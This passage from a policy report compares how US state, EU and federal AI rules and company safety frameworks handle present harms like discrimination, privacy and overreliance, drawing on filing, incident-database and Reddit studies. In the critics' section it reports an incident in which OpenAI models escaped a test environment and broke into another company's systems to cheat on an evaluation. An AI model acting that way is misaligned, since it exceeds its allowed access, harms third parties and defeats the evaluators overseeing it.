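Other laws can still cover harms that SB 53 leaves out. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, and discrimination and privacy have their own laws. These mostly apply once someone is using an AI system, though, while SB 53 is the one that makes developers explain their safety decisions when they release a model.

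### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the version introduced in the New York State Senate, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm arise from a single incident, so it excludes the present harms for the same reasons.

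The two laws differ more in enforcement. New York developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under the other law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state can enforce the New York law, so someone harmed by a model can't sue under it. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and a separate office opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

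That office could gradually widen what the public learns, because it can require developers to report or publish more to improve safety and transparency. From 2028, it must also write a yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law and include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could discuss injuries from false medical advice, for example. But the law's main duties would still concern catastrophic risk unless the legislature changed the definition.

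Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that the RAISE Act is unusual because most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. States therefore regulate both kinds of harm, but usually in separate laws that apply to different companies.

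### Europe's broad definition and its shorter list

Under the EU's definition, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products that use those models. The effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

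The EU act's wording fits harms that accumulate much better than California's does. If hundreds of companies build hiring tools on one model, a bias in that model can spread to all of those tools. Fundamental rights in the EU include protection from discrimination and the right to privacy, and the act's introductory text mentions threats to both among the risks that general-purpose models may pose.

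The act doesn't explain in detail how a developer should assess these risks. That is the job of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks isn't, and a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies. The list of risks changed between the first draft and the final version:

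| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Always assessed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Always assessed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed | Always assessed, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Listed | No longer a separate risk |
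| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Assessed only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk |

By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch, objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act. They argued that lawmakers had agreed to protect fundamental rights and that a voluntary code should not narrow what the law covered.

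Technology companies were pressing for a simpler code at the time. The best legal argument for moving discrimination is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A small, cheap model can reject applicants unfairly just as a large one can, and the newest models are not reliably worse. The EU also has separate rules for AI used in hiring, which apply to how a system is actually used and so may be better suited to finding bias.

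The counterargument is that the most capable models are also the ones many other companies build on. That makes homogenization a risk specific to a few very popular models, even if prejudice is not. The rules for hiring tools also require checks on one product at a time, so these checks could miss a flaw that shuts the same people out of jobs at many employers.

The final code still requires developers to list the risks that their model could pose besides the four, examine them and decide whether any are systemic. The code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment, and risks from false content. These examples relate to all five present harms. If a developer decides that one of these risks is systemic, it has to assess and reduce that risk as it would the risk of a cyberattack.

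But the developer makes that decision first, and it has little reason to give itself more work. A company could reasonably conclude that bias in its model is real but not systemic, and stop there. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website, has the same two-part structure. It treats the four risks as "primary" and adds any others specific to the model's capabilities. The limit to capabilities makes the second part narrower than it first appears, because emissions and dependence result at least as much from how many people use a model as from what it can do.

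### How the law brought manipulation back at OpenAI

A legal list of risks can change what a company covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but thirteen months later it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with legal compliance. The EU code is almost certainly the reason, because manipulation isn't on California's list.

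The change was smaller than it sounds. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining systemic risks are unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards, but manipulation has no capability tiers, so outsiders can't tell what result would count as unacceptable. The category also focuses on organised campaigns rather than on chatbots that make their own users dependent.

OpenAI's document also shows how a broad law can become narrower as companies put it into practice. The EU act refers to fundamental rights, the code makes them an optional part of a longer process, and OpenAI's framework doesn't mention fundamental rights or discrimination. The framework takes its figures from California's law, but the law counts people killed or seriously injured, while OpenAI's example counts only deaths. OpenAI may have considered discrimination privately and decided that it wasn't systemic, but if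 so, the public framework doesn't include its reasons.

The framework makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI plans to review the framework at least once a year and update it if the law or official guidance changes. European regulators could therefore influence what the framework covers without new legislation, for instance by explaining when they expect a developer to treat discrimination as systemic.

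### Washington's instructions to NIST

While Europe was finishing its code, the US government was trying to narrow its own broadest list of AI risks. In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide that the Generative AI Profile accompanies.

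The instruction to remove references to climate change, diversity and misinformation affects some present harms more than others. Removing references to climate change would weaken the case for measuring a model's emissions, but not necessarily the case for measuring its water or electricity use. NIST could also stop mentioning diversity and still tell companies to check whether a model treats equally qualified people differently. The Profile treats misinformation and confabulation as separate risks, although false answers can spread as misinformation. Privacy and overreliance aren't among the subjects to be removed.

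The same plan asked the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons. The administration had already renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's later work reflected those priorities. In September 2025, the center published an evaluation of the performance, security and censorship of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December, NIST released a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity.

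Since NIST's guidance is voluntary, removing a harm from it doesn't make the harm legal or stop a company from testing for it. But many companies use the guidance as a checklist, and OpenAI names it as an influence on its governance framework. If NIST removed a harm, a customer who wanted a supplier to test for it could no longer point to the federal standard.

### Pledges in late 2026

The White House made its own agreement with leading AI companies in September 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation, which the libertarian Cato Institute largely sees as a point in its favor. Under the first deadlines, which LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by December 31, and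 internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by January 31, 2027. It isn't known what would happen to a company that missed them.

These four commitments concern how a company organises its safety work, not which harms it works on. A safety team could test for bias and false medical advice as well as for help with weapons, but most companies have so far handled these subjects separately.

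The Dumfries House Principles, which followed in early December, are much broader. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, and the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. One of their main aims is to protect the environment, which is not an aim of any frontier safety framework from the four leading developers. The ten principles also call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and they refer to fairness and human dignity. LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

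The table compares how far each of these measures reaches.

| Measure | Discrimination | Privacy | Confabulation | Overreliance | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | No | Only in a catastrophic cyberattack or similar event | No | No | No |
| EU code, four named risks | No | Partly, through cyber offence | No | Only through harmful manipulation | No |
| EU code, other risks | If the developer finds it systemic | If the developer finds it systemic | If the developer finds it systemic | If the developer finds it systemic | If the developer finds it systemic |
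| White House deadlines | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Dumfries House Principles | Through fairness | Not a stated aim | Through honesty | Loosely, through human dignity | Yes |

Companies could interpret a principle such as honesty in many ways and still claim to have kept it. One might take it to require publishing how often its models make up answers, and another to require that its chatbot never claim to be human.

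Britain, where the principles originated, has no law on frontier models. The governing Labour Party promised one in 2024, but the government has not introduced it, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Ministers gained powers in 2026 to make rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by mid-October. For now, the government relies mostly on summits and on testing by its AI Security Institute.

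## What incident records and critics say about the division

Companies disclose the risks behind most AI malfunctions in their filings with US regulators, but behind fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy. Incident databases and social media posts provide plenty of evidence of present harms, though both tend to miss slow ones such as environmental damage. Critics argue that narrow safety frameworks divert attention and money from people AI already harms. Published research supports part of that argument, but the number of AI ethics papers has grown even as safety research overtook ethics research.

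### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable if they mislead people. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to check whether companies had acknowledged a kind of harm before their AI caused it. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 organisations that had provided or deployed the systems involved.

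An AI model sorted every incident and every passage about AI in the filings into one of 24 risk types, and the researchers then looked for matches. In November 2018, for example, a database recorded that Microsoft's face-analysis software attributed more negative emotions to Black basketball players than to white players. Microsoft had warned investors three months earlier that datasets might "contain biased information", so the incident counts as disclosed. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not mentioned that type of risk and did not add it afterwards, so the researchers count the incident as missed.

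They could make this comparison for 1,901 incidents, which had filings both before and after them. Companies had disclosed the risk type both times for 845 incidents, only afterwards for 99 and only beforehand for seven. They never disclosed it for the other 950, or half. The share varies a great deal with the kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | Never disclosed | Earlier incidents | Recent incidents |
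|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, including false information and security flaws | 33% | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discrimination, privacy, overreliance, toxic content and employment | 55–64% for each type | 76% (before 2024) | 30% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

The most striking figure, 98%, mostly concerns harms outside the five in this report. Discrimination, privacy loss and overreliance are in the middle row, and confabulation belongs with false information in the top one. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies report a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. That would explain the order, because customers leave a product that keeps giving wrong answers, and people who suffer discrimination or a privacy breach can sometimes sue, but hardly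 anyone has a legal claim over damage to public debate. The researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Companies differ in how much they disclose about the risks of overreliance. Tesla has warned investors since 2016 about accidents involving its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose the equivalent risks of their chatbots.

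The improvement since 2024 is less encouraging than it looks, because companies seem to have added general warnings about AI at around the same time, whatever had gone wrong with their own products. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Of 82 discrimination incidents at companies that had not already warned of that risk, just one led the company to mention discrimination in its next filing.

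The matching method is fairly reliable. The AI model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. In a separate check of 94 matched incidents, two AI models each classified the company's warning as describing the harm in 89 of them, though one of these models had also done the original sorting. Nearly half of the valid matches relied on a vague sentence, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", so a stricter test would have found fewer disclosures.

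Companies missed fewer incidents under looser tests. When the researchers sorted harms into seven broad groups instead of 24 types, companies missed 42% of incidents, and the share missed for social system harms fell from 98% to 58%. When any mention of any AI harm counted, companies still missed 26%. The gap between system failures and social system harms remains in every version, but its size depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the risks.

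These filings are a poor guide to how carefully a company tests its models, because their purpose is to protect investors. If a company has annual revenue of $300 billion, a $50 million settlement is less than 0.02% of that, and its lawyers could reasonably leave the risk out even if the victims were seriously harmed. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents.

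The study tests the idea that commercial pressure will make companies deal with whatever their safety frameworks leave out. This pressure appears real for products that malfunction, but it is weaker for harms to people who are not customers.

### What incident databases miss

A database can include only what somebody has reported. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, take their incidents from news articles, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). A job applicant who never learns that a model was involved in their rejection can't report it to a journalist. Incidents can also enter the records late. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when it was recorded, the median delay was 117 days.

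Incident totals depend on how each database collects and defines incidents, as well as on how much harm AI does. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD gathers its reports automatically and uses a broader definition. The paper treats a database's count as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents, because so many cases go unreported.

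Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 incident reports by hand and found that most of the incidents harmed people other than the person using the AI system. Developers who rely on complaints to find faults after a release may miss these harms, because a victim who has never used the product has no easy way to report a bad answer.

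The same researchers explain that slow harms rarely appear in their two databases because both define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it must be sudden. Nobody can date the warming caused by data centers, or a generation of doctors' loss of a skill, to a particular day. California's definition of a catastrophic risk has the same weakness because it also requires a single incident. A legislator who searched these databases for harms that the law had missed would therefore find few slow ones.

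AIAAIC, an independent database that covers environmental damage, logs broader "issues" as well as incidents. It had 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

Incident counts also can't show whether frameworks have the right priorities. Thousands of records confirm that present harms are real, but the absence of an AI-assisted pandemic from those records is very weak evidence of how likely one is next year.

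### Complaints on Reddit

Social media can reveal harms that never make the news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Google, used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It identified 575,000 that described a harm from AI or serious distress about one, and sorted them into categories drawn from the posts. A post could belong to more than one category.

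General frustration was the most common, at 45% of the posts, followed by false or inaccurate answers at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. About 74,000 posts, or 13%, concerned privacy. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist to discuss intrusive thoughts, then deleted the conversations and the account, and was still terrified that the chats would leak. The fear was itself a harm, but no incident database would include it because nothing had leaked.

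Posts about discrimination came largely from delivery drivers and other gig workers who believed an algorithm was paying them unfairly, while some job seekers objected to automated interviews. They all knew that software was making decisions about them, so the posts can't show how many people were treated unfairly without knowing it.

Reddit users also responded within days when a product changed. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT‑4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The posts suggest that emotional dependence can stay hidden while a chatbot is available and become obvious once the company takes it away.

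Over 70% of the posts described harm to the person who wrote them, and environmental damage came up only occasionally. The researchers point out that people find it hard to connect a harm on that scale with a particular AI product. Someone may notice a higher electricity bill without knowing whether a data center caused it.

The percentages describe Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. When two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had flagged as harms, only about 35 described harms. The researchers had accepted false alarms in order to catch as many harms as possible. The posts also don't prove that AI caused what people blamed it for. They are more useful as an early warning of what to investigate than as a measure of how common each harm is.

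### The critics' case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, includes a mild version of the criticism. It says that frameworks concentrate on some areas of risk, and that prominent risks such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images "receive less emphasis" as a result. It does not recommend that frameworks cover these harms. Among complaints on Reddit about misleading content, the largest group concerned abuse involving deepfakes (realistic fake images or video). Some people had become targets after a widely used AI tool added a feature that could remove clothing from photographs. Victims could not undo this harm, which the developer could have tested for before release.

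Domino and Weedon (2026) argue more broadly in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that companies make those choices with their own incentives in mind. Yet companies present risk as an objective property of a model, which experts can measure and reduce. Once everyone thinks of risk this way, the paper argues, responsibility passes to the laboratories and technical specialists who test models, and questions about people's rights and who should compensate them get less attention.

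Their main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent. Yet an OpenAI team had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May, and several human decisions about the test had contributed. The independent investigation described those decisions but treated governance as outside its scope. The incident is good evidence that a focus on the model can distract from the people running it. It doesn't show that frameworks should include discrimination or privacy, because it involved a danger they already cover.

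Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that the scope of safety frameworks determines whose injuries count. Frameworks have triggers for weapons and loss of control, but most have none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. The frameworks determine which tests companies build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published. Silva and Oduro reject the assumption that discrimination is a lesser harm. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and prosperous man, as if he stood for all of humanity. On this view, a disaster for Black people is classed as bias, whereas a threat to him would be classed as a catastrophe.

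Critics quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as an example of the view they oppose. Hinton considers bias and discrimination a less serious threat to humanity than the possibility that AI will replace people as the most intelligent beings. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how likely AI is to do so. They also disagree about whether a harm that would affect everyone should automatically take priority over one that has affected a particular group for generations.

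### What the research record shows

Silva and Oduro tested part of their argument on 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. They used an AI model to classify the papers by title and abstract. A paper counted as AI safety if its main subject was controlling, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and as AI ethics if its subject was harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or privacy loss.

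| Field | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (about 5%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety research has clearly gained ground, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose slightly. At the technical conferences, where most AI researchers publish, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. The critics are therefore right that the balance of attention has shifted, but these figures don't show that safety research replaced ethics research that would otherwise have existed.

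Academic researchers still write far more about discrimination than about the catastrophes in the frameworks. Over the six years, 1,778 papers were mainly about fairness and discrimination, and 976 were about privacy and surveillance. Only 28 were mainly about biological risk, tests of dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or methods of controlling them. Most safety papers studied how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Companies do much of their testing for dangerous capabilities in-house, so conference papers understate it. Environmental damage was the least studied present harm, sharing a category of 33 papers with other effects on society.

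The critics have better evidence for their claim that safety researchers pay little attention to who gets hurt. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which normally required the model to class a paper about social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and add a check that avoids it. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

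*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) used a much broader definition of safety and found a similar gap. Many of the 210 safety tests it reviewed measure bias, usually with fixed questions. Researchers have long known that the same failure can hurt vulnerable groups more than others, but the tests rarely reflect this.

The claim that funding follows the frameworks' scope is harder to assess. Silva and Oduro counted papers, not budgets or staff. A paper on the inner workings of a large model may cost far more than one based on interviews, so equal numbers of papers could hide very unequal spending. The count also doesn't establish why safety research grew. Frameworks may have encouraged it, but the rapid growth began between 2023 and 2024, when language models were spreading quickly and would have attracted researchers anyway.

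### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

One argument for a narrow framework is that a release threshold works only if it is rarely triggered by mistake. Suppose that a company has four tests that can each stop a release, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Now suppose that the company adds 20 tests for bias, privacy, accuracy and emotional dependence, with the same error rate and the same power to stop a release:

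1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Most safe models would now fail at least one test. Managers would get used to overruling the tests or loosen them all, and could then ignore a real warning about biological weapons. The numbers are invented, but the quality of existing tests makes the worry reasonable. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety tests distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A company that combined all its tests would have no sound way to weigh a small rise in biased answers against a small rise in dangerous knowledge.

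This is a strong objection to making every harm grounds for stopping a release, but it doesn't rule out public limits with milder consequences, such as a duty to fix the fault within a month.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with contributors from many countries, supports a division along these lines. It recommends capability thresholds before release for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, quick containment for frequent harms that spread fast, and sustained monitoring for harms that build up over time. Slow harms may well need a different system, but most of the 24 countries in the report's assessment lack a key part of it. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

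Defenders of narrow frameworks can also point out that existing law already covers many present harms and can change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Meta, which stopped using face recognition on Facebook in 2021, less than a year after a judge approved a $650 million settlement over users' privacy. The comparison of filings and incidents also fits this argument, since companies disclosed discrimination and privacy risks far more often than harms for which nobody can sue.

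The same study also shows the limits of this argument. Companies failed to disclose the risk behind 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, even though fraud is illegal everywhere. In most of these cases an outsider had misused the AI system, and US law largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. A law against a harm does little to change a developer's behavior if the developer isn't liable. Discrimination law has a similar gap when an employer uses a model and the applicant can't find out why it rejected them. Courts are still deciding which law applies to emotional dependence.

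### Where the two research communities agree

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly ignore one another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and 59 tried to combine the two. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. An AI model scored the papers, and the two researchers at first agreed only moderately on the ones they checked, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

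Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some advantages in this separation. It lets each field develop its own methods and work without constantly arguing about values. But problems involving both fields can go unnoticed, and one field may spend years rediscovering what the other already knows. Their study left out funding, although they think it may be a major cause of the hostility.

Despite the lack of contact, the fields share several concerns. Researchers in both want to understand why models produce the answers they do, distrust many of the tests that developers rely on, and consider current governance too weak. Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field, about three-quarters from each side discussed what evidence a claim of safety needs. These papers contested a risk or remedy in only 1.4% of the coded cases, and usually endorsed it or accepted it with conditions. The dispute is therefore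 much more about priorities than about whether the other side's harms are real.

The two fields also need each other because protecting people from one harm can make another worse. Silva and Oduro list several papers showing that filters for toxic language and hate speech work badly for racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer might add such a filter, see fewer harmful answers in its tests and release the model. Unless someone also checks whose ordinary speech the filter blocks, the developer's safety work will have introduced discrimination.
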